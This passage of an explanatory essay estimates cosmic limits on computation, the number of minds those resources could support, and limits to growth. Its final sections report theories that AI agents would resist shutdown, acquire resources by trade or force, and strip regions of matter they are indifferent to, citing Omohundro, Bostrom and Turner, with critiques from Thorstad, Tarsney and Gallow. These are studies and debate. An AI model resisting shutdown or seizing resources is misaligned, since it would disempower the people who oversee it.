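| When and how the energy is used | Erasures, case A | Erasures, case B |
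|---|---|---|
| Limit at today's sky temperature | 1 × 10⁸⁴ | 2 × 10⁷⁹ |
| Spread over 10³³ years | 1 × 10⁸⁸ | 3 × 10⁸³ |
| Limit at the de Sitter temperature | 2 × 10¹¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁰⁹ |

With a deadline of 10³³ years, waiting multiplies the total number of erasures by 10,000 to 20,000, not by 10³⁰. The machines would run at a few ten-thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, and the sky will be colder than that in less than 200 billion years. A civilization could make more and thinner radiators, but a hundred times the radiator area would only roughly triple the number of erasures.

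### Order as the resource

In a comment, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel dispute the idea that waiting helps at all. Hanson's blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* restates the claim they reject, that a charged battery or a raised weight can power 10³⁰ times more computing if its owner leaves it unused until the sky is cold.

Bennett and colleagues first build a model in which that claim is true. The civilization has a memory full of random bits, a machine that erases them, a store of energy and a sky that cools on a fixed schedule. The store can supply work but cannot absorb entropy, so the entropy from each erased bit must go into the sky. This takes kT ln 2 of energy per bit, where T is the sky's temperature, so the store lasts longer when the sky is colder.

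They object that hardly anything in the universe resembles this store. Real matter contains hot and cold parts, and it can take in entropy as well as supply energy. Suppose a civilization has two blocks, each of which needs one joule to warm by one degree. One is at 400 K and the other at 100 K. A heat engine between them powers the eraser, which moves entropy from the memory into the colder block. The process can continue until both blocks reach 250 K. By then their entropy has risen by

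$$\ln\frac{250^2}{400\times100} = 0.45\ \text{joules per kelvin}$$

which is the entropy of 4.7 × 10²² erased bits. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the calculation. One bit of negentropy has erased one bit of memory, and it would do the same at any time.

The blocks still hold all their energy, so the civilization can use them again when the sky is colder. For matter at temperature T_R that needs C joules to warm by one degree, Bennett and colleagues find that the difference from a sky at temperature T can pay for

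$$N = \frac{C\,(T_R - T)}{kT\ln 2} - \frac{C}{k}\log_2\frac{T_R}{T}$$

erasures. The two blocks at 250 K would provide 1.8 × 10²⁵ under today's sky and about a thousand times as many under a sky a thousand times colder. If the civilization had left the blocks at 400 K and 100 K until then, it could have erased exactly 4.7 × 10²² more bits. Early computing has cost it one future erasure for each present one, a few parts in a million of the total.

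A civilization would lose far more by letting the heat escape into today's sky. Bennett and colleagues compare a greedy strategy, which uses the temperature difference between matter and sky as soon as it appears, with a patient one that waits for the lowest temperature. The greedy civilization gets one large batch of erasures at the start. After that, its matter is only slightly warmer than the sky at each step, and the number of erasures per step is proportional to the square of that temperature difference. If it divides the cooling into twice as many steps, each yields a quarter as much, so the total from these later steps halves. A civilization that keeps up with the sky continuously gets almost nothing after the first batch.

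So waiting does help with this last resource, the warmth of matter that has already reached one uniform temperature. But even then the civilization can put off waiting by building an insulated box, trapping some of the sky's radiation inside and releasing its waste heat into the box. Because it still controls the contents, it can extract that heat later and pass it to a colder sky. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the civilization has no reason to wait before it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within that matter.

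### What survives of the case for waiting

The reply's thermodynamic argument is convincing, and it refutes the general claim that doing one computation today means giving up 10³⁰ future ones. Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarized his argument fairly. He and his co-authors also helped them by email, but did not endorse the reply's model, and do not seem to have published a response.

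In practice, the size of the boxes limits how much a civilization could compute early without loss. Today's sky radiation holds about two billion bits of entropy per cubic metre. The entropy of 10⁸⁴ erasures, held as radiation at that temperature, would fill about four times the volume of case A. A civilization could do a great deal of computing before it needed a container that large, but it could hardly use most of its fusion energy that way. Once it began radiating into the open sky, the argument for waiting would apply again.

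Bennett and colleagues leave several practical questions open, including how well insulation can work and how slowly matter exchanges heat with a nearly empty sky. They also mention that the full gain requires light to carry energy in extremely small amounts. If photons had even a mass far too small for experiments to detect, radiation could not carry heat away at the lowest temperatures.

Speed sets another limit, since fast steps waste energy and slow ones let errors build up. If a and b stand for the sizes of these two effects, the entropy produced by a step lasting time τ is roughly

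$$s = \frac{a}{\tau} + b\,\tau$$

which is lowest when τ = √(a/b). If stored negentropy is the scarce resource, Bennett and colleagues point out, this gives a best rate for using it. A civilization that ran much slower than that would waste its supply on repairs.

Large black holes already provide cold surroundings. One of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K, and Gurses notes that it can serve as a heat sink. But the hole is a small target, so a radiator at a thousandth of a kelvin that surrounded it completely could pass it only about 40 megawatts. That is enough for slow, energy-efficient computing, but not for a galaxy's worth of activity.

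A civilization might also need the results of its computing early enough to influence the fate of the universe, according to an argument in the online discussion *In physical eschatology is aestivation a sound strategy*. If so, sleeping until the sky cooled would deliver those results too late.

The dispute also affects how much territory a civilization would want. Sandberg and colleagues found that one supercluster used late would outperform the rest of the reachable universe used early, so waiting could partly replace expansion. On Bennett and colleagues' account, a civilization that wanted as much computation as possible would have another reason to expand, which is to collect cold, uniform matter that others considered worthless. This matter could power nothing by itself, but it could be used to build containers, and each new container would postpone the need to wait.

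### The most that any civilization could compute

If dark energy is constant, a civilization can do only a finite amount of computation however long it waits, because it can collect only a finite amount of energy and erasing a bit always takes some minimum energy. Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, estimate that limit for a civilization that brings all its energy to one place. In their scenario, machines spread outward at nearly the speed of light, convert all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. They might convert the matter by making tiny black holes, which would evaporate almost immediately.

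Beams sent from more than halfway to the horizon would never arrive, which leaves one-eighth of the volume. Krauss and Starkman calculate that expansion reduces the energy from that volume by another factor of eight. The civilization therefore receives 1/64 of the energy in the matter now inside its horizon, or 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ J. Spending it all at the de Sitter temperature gives

$$\frac{3.5\times10^{67}\ \text{J}}{k\,T_{dS}\ln 2} \approx 1.35\times10^{120}\ \text{bits}$$

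The second factor of eight appears too large, because the calculation thins out the matter as space expands but does not enlarge the volume it fills. If each region keeps its mass, the share is about 1/22, which gives three times as much energy as the calculation does. The assumption that dark matter works as fuel is more important, because with ordinary matter alone the total falls to roughly a sixth.

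Krauss and Starkman also consider processing the matter where it lies and sending home only the results. This avoids losing energy on the way, but each outpost has to finish before it loses contact, and the civilization processes about a sixth as many bits. The comparison reverses if dark energy grows stronger with time, because the horizon would get hotter and computing early would take less energy. Spreading the work out could then be up to 10¹⁰ times better in one example.

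Gurses uses entropy to derive a higher limit, about 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations for everything inside one horizon. Every erasure must release entropy into its surroundings, and the horizon can hold only about 3 × 10¹²² k. Gurses assumes that dark energy stays constant, that the second law also applies to horizons and that no region can contain more entropy than its horizon allows, but does not consider where the energy would come from.

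The two limits differ by a factor of about 350, which has three sources:

| What Gurses does differently | Factor |
|---|---|
| Sets no requirement that the energy come from matter | 3.5 |
| Subtracts nothing for distance or for stretched beams | 64 |
| Uses the final expansion rate, not the present one | 1.6 |

Gurses's figure equals the number of erasures that all the energy inside the final horizon could power at the de Sitter temperature. Nearly all of that energy would be dark energy, which nobody knows how to use. The lower figure is therefore closer to what a civilization could attempt, although it still requires perfect conversion, machines that work at 10⁻³⁰ K and protons that do not decay.

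Krauss and Starkman also express their limit as a date. Moore's law, in the form they use, is the observation that computing power doubles about every 18 months, and they conclude that it cannot continue for more than 600 years. The arithmetic is short:

$$\log_2\left(1.35\times10^{120}\right) \approx 399$$

Starting from a single bit, 399 doublings take 599 years at 18 months each, or about 800 years at two years each. Real computers did not start from one bit, and the limit applies to all the computing ever done, not to the speed of a single machine. If a computer as fast as El Capitan doubled its speed every 18 months, it would reach the limit in about 460 years. The full factor of 10³⁰ that Sandberg and colleagues hoped to gain by waiting a trillion years is only 100 doublings, or 150 years of growth at that rate.

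## How many minds that supports, and how fast growth would use it up

Converting computation into minds takes one more number, the amount of computing that a single mind needs. Nick Bostrom's 2003 estimate for the Virgo Supercluster shows the method at its simplest. He took 10¹³ stars, 10⁴² operations per second from each (Bradbury's figure for a computer powered by one star) and 10¹⁷ operations per second for a human mind:

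$$\frac{10^{13}\times10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

The supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for a century, that is 10³⁸ lives per century, or about 3 × 10²⁸ per second. Bostrom wanted to show how much a civilization loses by delaying settlement, but he concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For biological humans, he assumed 10 billion around each star, which gives 10²³ people.

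The star count is about right if the supercluster has the same proportions as case A, since its 1.5 × 10¹⁵ solar masses would then include about 1.2 × 10¹³ solar masses of stars. At 10⁻¹⁶ J per operation, as in Bradbury's design, each of Bostrom's minds would use 10 watts, compared with about 20 for a human brain. In effect, Bostrom assumed hardware twice as efficient as a brain, powered by all the light in the supercluster.

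### Why later estimates differ

Bostrom later estimated that everything humanity could reach would support at least 10⁵⁸ lives. Pablo's (2022) entry for the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki gives Bostrom's range for the number of reachable stars as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, puts the total computation at 10⁸⁵ operations. That matches 10²⁰ stars, each powering 10⁴⁷ operations per second for 10¹⁸ seconds. Gurses cites the same rate for a swarm of computers running at the Landauer limit around one star.

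| Input | 2003 | Later figure | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10²⁰ | 10⁷ |
| Operations per second from each star | 10⁴² | 10⁴⁷ | 10⁵ |
| Time counted | 100 years | 32 billion years | 3 × 10⁸ |
| Operations per second for one mind | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ | 1 |

The largest factor in the difference between the two figures is that one adds up billions of years and the other only a century, so they conflict less than they seem to. Both use the same assumption about minds.

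*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) estimates the number of digital minds from available power rather than from computing operations. It assumes that each mind uses 20 W, like a human brain, and that digital minds together use 1% of the available light.

| Region | Biological lives per century | Digital lives per century | Total digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
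| The Solar System | 10¹⁹ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁰ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |
| Everything reachable | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁴⁴ | 10⁵⁴ |

Two of the biological figures differ from the published ones. Newberry gives 10²⁵ lives for the Milky Way, but the stated method is to multiply the Solar System's 2 × 10¹⁹ lives by at least 100 billion stars, which yields 10³⁰. The published figure for everything reachable, 10³⁵, is too low for the same reason.

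The gap between the biological and digital columns comes mostly from the ecosystem that biological people need and digital minds don't, and little of it comes from brains. Earth receives about 16 million watts of sunlight for each person in Newberry's population, and oceans, deserts and forests absorb nearly all of it.

Newberry's digital total is about 10,000 times lower than Bostrom's later one, mainly because of the power each mind uses. Bostrom assumes that 10²⁶ W supports 10⁴⁷ operations per second. At that efficiency, each mind needs only a tenth of a milliwatt, 200,000 times less than in Newberry's estimate. Newberry also assumes that 99% of the light goes unused, but counts more stars over a longer period, which makes up for some of the difference.

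### How much computing one mind takes

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and compared several ways of answering that question. He measures computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

One way to estimate the brain's computation is to count its signals. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its neurons, and roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross them each second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations per signal, which he thinks is enough to cover learning as well, and gets 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* does a cruder version of this calculation, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 operations per second per synapse to get 10¹⁶ operations per second. It adds that 100 operations per second may be too few to simulate a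 synapse faithfully.

Another approach scales up from a part of the brain that engineers can imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does the work of about 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is up to 100,000 times larger, which puts the whole brain at about 10¹⁴. But Moravec counted only the detection of edges and motion, and the retina also does other things, such as predicting where a moving object will be. Newer models that predict the retina's signals need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and scaling those up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. Carlsmith gives these results less weight because the retina is unusually specialized and probably adapts less than the rest of the brain.

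The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit on the computation needed to match it. At body temperature, the brain's 20 W is enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. If each useful operation in the brain requires at least one erasure, a computer should not need more than 7 × 10²¹ operations per second to match it. Carlsmith finds this argument persuasive but not conclusive.

He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do what a brain can do, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. These figures do not show whether the computer would have a person's experiences. A program that worked nothing like a brain might need much less computing power.

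Memory could matter as much as speed. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation whose synapse strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes. The computer could not hold that much, so the program had to rebuild the simulated brain's wiring at every time step.

Present AI hardware is less efficient than a brain by this measure. Gurses lists a server that draws up to 10.2 kilowatts for eight processors, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Matching Carlsmith's central figure would therefore take about 1.3 kilowatts, some 60 times the power of a brain. All the electricity that data centres used in 2025 could have run the equivalent of 43 million brains on such servers. The number would be 4 billion at the low end of Carlsmith's main range and 430,000 at the high end. These estimates compare power ratings, not finished work, and an AI system may need far more or far fewer operations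 than a brain for the same task.

### Lives in case A and case B

The fusion energy in case A pays for about 10⁸² bit erasures at 300 K. Gurses counts a floating-point operation on 64-bit numbers as at least 64 bit operations. If each of those erases one bit, and a mind runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a century, one life takes

$$10^{15}\times64\times3.16\times10^{9}\ \text{s} = 2.0\times10^{26}\ \text{erasures}$$

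and case A supports

$$\frac{10^{82}}{2.0\times10^{26}} \approx 5\times10^{55}\ \text{lives}$$

The same calculation for case B gives 8 × 10⁵⁰, compared with the roughly 10¹¹ people who have ever lived. Each of these artificial minds would run on 0.18 milliwatts, so a century of thought would use 580 kilojoules, roughly the food energy in a large banana.

The table below changes one assumption at a time.

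| Changed assumption | Lives, case A | Lives, case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10⁵⁵ | 8 × 10⁵⁰ |
| A mind needs 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10⁵⁷ | 8 × 10⁵² |
| A mind needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10⁵³ | 8 × 10⁴⁸ |
| A mind needs 10²¹ FLOP/s | 5 × 10⁴⁹ | 8 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 16-bit arithmetic is enough | 2 × 10⁵⁶ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Starlight replaces fusion | 3 × 10⁵³ | 3 × 10⁴⁹ |
| Ordinary matter turns completely into energy | 8 × 10⁵⁷ | 1 × 10⁵³ |
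| The energy lasts 10³³ years under a colder sky | 5 × 10⁶¹ | 2 × 10⁵⁷ |
| Hardware only matches a brain (20 W per mind) | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 7 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Hardware stays at the AI server's efficiency | 8 × 10⁴⁸ | 1 × 10⁴⁴ |

Hardware efficiency and the choice to wait affect the number of lives most, by factors of several million and about a million respectively. Carlsmith's main range for the brain's computation spans a factor of 10,000. Choosing case A over case B multiplies the number of lives by about 70,000, so learning to build computers near the Landauer limit would increase that number more than owning the larger region would. Even the smallest number in the table is 10³³ times the number of people who have ever lived.

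The base figure could still be too high, because it assumes 64 erasures per floating-point operation, and real circuits switch many more times than that to produce one result. It could also be too low, because reversible computers would need far fewer erasures. At one erasure for every ten billion steps, the same energy would support ten billion times as many lives, and something other than energy would limit the number.

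One of those limits is storage. At 10,000 terabytes per mind, the solid matter in case A could hold about 2 × 10⁵¹ minds at once. Ordinary computers would be limited first by how fast they could shed heat. If all that matter were made into radiators at 300 K, about 10⁴⁹ minds could run at once for 560 million years, until the fusion energy ran out.

All these figures are also for human-sized minds. A fruit fly has about a millionth as many neurons as a person, so if computing needs scale with neurons, the same supply would run a million times as many minds of that size, or correspondingly fewer minds much larger than ours. These counts don't measure how good the lives would be or how much they should matter.

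### Doublings and dates

Growth can quickly use up even totals like these. Raising data centres' power use from the 2025 average of 55 gigawatts to the output of the Sun would take about 53 doublings. Only 43 more would raise it to 10¹³ suns, the light output of Bostrom's supercluster.

The next table shows when demand would reach each level if it grew from the 2025 figure at a constant rate. These dates are not forecasts.

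| Growth | Doubling time | One Sun | 10¹³ suns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% a year | 30 years | 3630 | 4950 |
| 10% a year | 7.3 years | 2410 | 2720 |
| 25% a year | 3.1 years | 2190 | 2320 |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 2078 | 2121 |
| 100% a month | 1 month | 2029 | 2033 |

Nobody could meet any of the dates in the last column, because the Virgo Supercluster is 110 million light-years wide. Demand that took 110 million years to reach 10¹³ suns would grow by an average of only 0.00006% a year.

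Earth would limit growth much sooner. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source, so fusion power would not remove the limit. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* puts the end of growth in energy use on Earth within a century or two, since continued growth would make the planet as hot as the Sun within 1,000 years. Any further growth would have to take place in space.

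Growth also means that the size of the region has little effect on how long its energy lasts. Humanity's energy use in 2025, held constant, would take about 5 × 10⁴⁰ years to exhaust the fusion energy in case A. If it grew by 2% a year, and distance were no obstacle, the same energy would last about 4,500 years, and the energy in case B about 4,000. Case A has 70,000 times as much fuel as case B, but it would last less than six centuries longer. Krauss and Starkman used the same reasoning to reach their 600-year limit on Moore's law.

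### Why supply cannot keep up

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, work out how fast supply itself could grow. Suppose a civilization expands in all directions at speed v through matter of average density ρ. After time t it has reached a mass of

$$M = \frac{4\pi}{3}\,\rho\,v^3t^3$$

which grows at a relative rate of

$$\frac{1}{M}\frac{dM}{dt} = \frac{3}{t}$$

| Time since expansion began | Fastest growth in territory |
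|---|---|
| 100 years | 3% a year |
| 1,000 years | 0.3% a year |
| 10,000 years | 0.03% a year |
| 1 million years | 0.0003% a year |

The second formula does not include speed. Faster ships would give a civilization more matter at every date, but its territory would grow by the same percentage each year as it would with slower ships. Demand that rises by a constant percentage, however small, eventually overtakes any such supply.

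If a civilization already used all the Sun's light and its demand grew at a familiar rate of 2% a year, demand would exceed supply after about 800 years, even if it expanded at the speed of light and built instantly. This estimate uses the density of stars near the Sun, about 0.004 per cubic light-year, and assumes that every star is as bright as the Sun.

The actual supply of matter would also grow unevenly. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that reaching the far side of the Milky Way would take at least 60,000 years. Beyond the small nearby galaxies, most of which are within a million light-years, there is little matter to collect before Andromeda. Over billions of years, the expansion of the universe further slows the growth in reachable matter and eventually stops it.

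Better technology could keep output growing for a while after territorial expansion can no longer keep up. Going from the AI server's efficiency to the Landauer limit would allow about 23 doublings of output, or 800 years of growth at 2% a year. More efficient software would add some more. But each of these improvements can be made only once, and after they run out, output can grow only as fast as the supply of resources.

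### Whether value could keep growing

Many economists would object that economies produce value, not matter, and that people can keep valuing the same matter more highly. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Malani describes this long dispute as one between people who point to finite resources and people who expect productivity and substitution to relax the limits. He thinks the two sides have lacked a common framework for settling it.

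Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* gives a simple argument for a limit to growth. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

Hanson, in *Limits To Growth*, asks what so much value would mean to the person enjoying it. He considers 10,000 years of growth at a doubling every 15 years, which multiplies the economy by 10²⁰⁰. If the number of people cannot grow by anything like that much, individual living standards would have to rise by factors such as 10¹⁴⁰. Suppose that wellbeing rises with the square root of income, a common way of modelling people who dislike risk. Someone at subsistence could take a certain twentyfold raise, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and get the 10¹⁴⁰-fold raise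 only if every one came up 1. The expected gain from the dice is

$$10^{-69}\times\sqrt{10^{140}} = 10$$

compared with an increase of about 3.5 from the twentyfold raise. This person should choose the dice. Hanson doubts that any experience could be that good for creatures like us.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied by imagining a person with a perfect virtual reality machine, in which whatever they think of happens. If this person accepts the simulation as a substitute for reality, Caplan asked, why not say that their standard of living is infinitely greater than ours? Hanson answered that this person would probably refuse to give up half their income for an arbitrarily small chance of using the machine. That seems right for human beings, but Hanson allows that someone could perhaps design creatures with stronger tastes, so his argument does not cover every possible mind.

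In a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky imagines a year in which every second is as valuable as everything the world now produces in a year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would take about 9,150 years to become as valuable as a galaxy in which every atom was a person having such a year. Another 1,200 years of growth would require something 20 billion times as valuable as that galaxy. He concedes that this does not prove the growth impossible, but he sees no good reason to expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last that long.

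Scientific American makes a more practical argument. If energy use stayed flat while the economy grew without limit, activities that use little energy would have to make up almost all of the economy. Energy would become such a tiny share of spending that one modestly rich person could buy the world's whole supply. Since everyone needs energy, its price would rise long before that. This does not rule out growth in value, but it suggests that value cannot become completely independent of energy.

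The dispute hardly affects how many minds could be supported. Someone might value one symphony more than another that took the same energy to compose, but a mind that needs 0.18 milliwatts would need the same power however much its work was valued. Rising value could make a fixed population better off, but it could not supply the energy for a population that kept growing.

### The Malthusian argument for copyable minds

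In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to grow until food per person falls to the minimum that keeps people alive. More generally, if total supply grows at rate g and population at rate n, the supply per head grows at

$$g - n$$

Each person's share shrinks whenever population growth, n, stays above economic growth, g. For the past two centuries economic output has grown faster than population, raising average world income to about twenty times subsistence by Hanson's estimate. He argues that this cannot last, and that within the next million years economic growth must fall below the rate at which populations could grow.

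Copying would bring that point much closer. Raising a human takes about two decades, but software can copy itself in minutes. Bostrom has applied the argument to digital minds, whose number could increase as fast as anyone could build hardware to run them. In a competitive market, a copy that earned more than its energy and hardware cost would make a profit for whoever created it, so someone would create another. Each new copy would add to the supply of labour and lower wages, until they fell to the cost of running one more mind and copying was no longer profitable. Hanson has predicted this outcome for economies of emulated brains.

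Humans who lived on wages would struggle to support themselves well before that. A human body uses about 100 watts, as much as half a million artificial minds at 0.18 milliwatts each. If such minds could do the same work, competition could drive wages far below the cost of feeding a person while the minds still earned more than they needed to run.

Karnofsky expects copyable minds to speed up economic growth too, because there would be more researchers and inventors. He calculates that an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years before reaching limits like those above, or every month for at most 20 years. Faster growth would delay shortages only until the economy reached those physical limits.

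A larger territory would do little to delay shortages if the population kept doubling. Starting from one mind, the population would reach the 10⁴⁹ minds that case A could run at once after 163 doublings. It would reach the limit for case B, which has less solid matter for radiators, after 150.

### Why growth could end without poverty

All of this makes a strong case that the number of minds must eventually stop growing, but a weaker one that minds would live at subsistence. Physics allows growth to end either because each mind's share has fallen to the minimum or because minds have stopped making copies while resources are still plentiful.

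The Malthusian outcome depends on populations growing whenever they can. Humans are a clear counterexample so far, since birth rates have fallen in most countries as people have become richer. Artificial minds might not want to copy themselves either, depending on their goals, which their designers may be able to influence.

Competition is a good reason to doubt that voluntary restraint would work. Suppose that one mind in a billion starts copying itself, and that it and its copies double in number every year while all other minds keep their numbers constant. After 30 years, the copiers are half the population. Restraint by nearly everyone would therefore fail unless something also restrained the few who disagreed. Falling human birth rates are only weak evidence against this, because two centuries is a short time for this kind of selection to act on humans, and it could act much faster on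 software.

Agreements or a single authority could supply that restraint. Bostrom calls a civilization under such an authority a "singleton". Sandberg and colleagues suggest that rules agreed before settlers leave home could stay in force even after the colonies lose contact, especially if the rules enforce themselves. A limit on copying could be such a rule, but every colony would have to keep it for as long as the supply lasted, and neighbours would have to be able to contain any errors or defections. A common authority might make poverty avoidable, but it would also let very few people or minds decide who may exist.

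Whether a mind runs short also depends on what it owns. In the market described above, copying lowers the price of labour but does not make a mind that owns a star any poorer. A civilization could therefore contain enormous numbers of minds that earn barely enough to run and a few owners with far more than they need. Its average income would be well above subsistence, even though most of its minds would be close to it.

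The restraint needed is small when measured in doublings. If the population of case A stopped growing ten doublings short of its maximum, it would have completed 153 of the 163 possible doublings, and each mind could use about 1,000 times the minimum. Keeping the population at that size would be harder than reaching it. If one in every billion minds then began doubling in number every year and nobody intervened, they would use up the entire surplus in 40 years.

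## Whether an artificial mind would ever have enough

Whether an artificial mind would run short depends on its goals as well as on the size of the supply. At 0.18 milliwatts per mind, the fusion energy in case B, the Local Group, could support about 8 × 10⁵⁰ artificial lives. A mind whose only goal was satiable, such as giving a billion copies of itself a century each, would need about one part in 10⁴² of that energy. A mind with an open-ended goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, would use all of it and then have reason to want case A as well, because any finite supply is scarce for such a goal.

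Many goals fall in between. The value of resources might keep rising but more and more slowly, so that each doubling adds the same amount. A mind with such a goal would always accept more, but it might not risk much to get it.

### Why most goals favour having more

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, meaning tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates this with a robot built only to play chess. The robot would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess when off. It would also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them.

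If others already hold those resources, the robot could trade for them or take them by force. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) lists both, and adds that such systems would try to get more out of what they have. An efficiency improvement uses resources once, then benefits the system for the rest of its life.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separates the argument into two claims. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The second is that certain means, including resources, improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. Bostrom argues that even an AI without rivals could use more than it needs to run its own mind comfortably, because mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything it valued, such as faster thought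 or additional lives. Once it had launched one successful self-copying probe, it could claim a large part of the universe with little further effort, so even resources of marginal value might be worth collecting.

The same applies to an AI that cares only about software. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that such an AI would still need matter and energy to build and cool its hardware.

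Bostrom limits the claim in two ways. An agent with no easy way to expand may find that expanding isn't worth the resources. And if powerful rivals exist, or might exist, strategic considerations could change the conclusion in ways he thinks nobody fully understands.

### What the formal models assume

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the argument into mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their agent acts in a universe divided into separate regions. It assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds up the values and always finds the plan with the highest total. Its actions can require or produce resources.

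Suppose the agent could extract resources from one region by a plan that pays for itself, as solar panels eventually repay the energy it took to make them. Let u be the most value it could achieve in all the other regions without those resources, and u′ the value it could achieve there with them. Let Δ be the most that the state of the region itself could matter to the agent. The agent is then certain to extract the resources if

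$$u' > u + \Delta$$

For an agent that is indifferent to the region, Δ is zero, and any gain elsewhere is enough.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Burning a bit ruins it permanently but yields one unit of energy, which the agent can spend to change a 0 into a 1. If the agent cares about a region of ten bits, six of them 0, it could burn three of the 0s to fix the other three and finish with seven 1s. If it also burned a region of four bits that it doesn't care about, it would need to burn only one of the 0s and would finish with nine 1s.

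The physicist Frank Tipler has suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere is not enough to ensure this, because an agent that is indifferent to a region will still strip it unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. What an agent would give up by sparing Earth therefore matters even in a universe full of unclaimed stars.

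Their result requires the agent to want something it doesn't yet have. If all ten bits in the first region were already 1, the agent would gain nothing by burning the second region and would no longer be certain to do it. But it still might, because the model includes no penalty for doing so. A satisfied agent would need a small additional reason to leave its neighbours alone.

Other theorems are about options rather than resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains the best-known ones, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward. They define the power of a state s as

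$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;E\big[V^*(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have.

Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. For example, suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another to a choice of three. If the values of the four outcomes are random, the best one is behind the second door three times out of four. Shutdown resembles the first door, so most agents seeking the best outcome avoid it. But Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents that value the future almost as much as the present would also tend to accumulate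 resources at others' expense.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) assumes only that an agent maximizes the expected value of the final outcome and that its values are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. It drops the assumption that agents collect rewards step by step. Power still tends to be useful to such agents in several precise senses, but Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict what the agents will choose.

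In his proof, an agent chooses between two paths. With ten possible outcomes, for example, the first path lets the agent rule out one and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each.

| Agent | Chance of success on the first path | Chance of success on the second path |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied by nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
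| Satisfied by only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please takes the first path, and one that is hard to please takes the second. Both want power, so an observer cannot predict an agent's path from that desire alone.

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney expects such power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good without it or seeking it has serious drawbacks. A single civilization facing an unclaimed supercluster would be close to this situation. The theory predicts much less about an AI surrounded by rivals of similar strength, because that AI would not have a good chance of gaining such power.

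### Goals with limits

An agent doesn't always pursue what would be useful to it. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that predictions of catastrophe depend on the claim that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is much stronger than the claim that resources are useful to them.

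He also objects to counting options. Suppose designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent could never leave, such as counting different sheep. With enough of these states, Turner's theorem would favour entering the network over staying active. A sensible agent would probably treat all the sheep as much the same, which would mean that the number of states each option leads to is not a good guide to the agent's behaviour.

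Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to test the claim for an agent with randomly selected desires. Gallow finds some bias toward keeping options open, but no reason to think the agent is more likely than not to acquire resources. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

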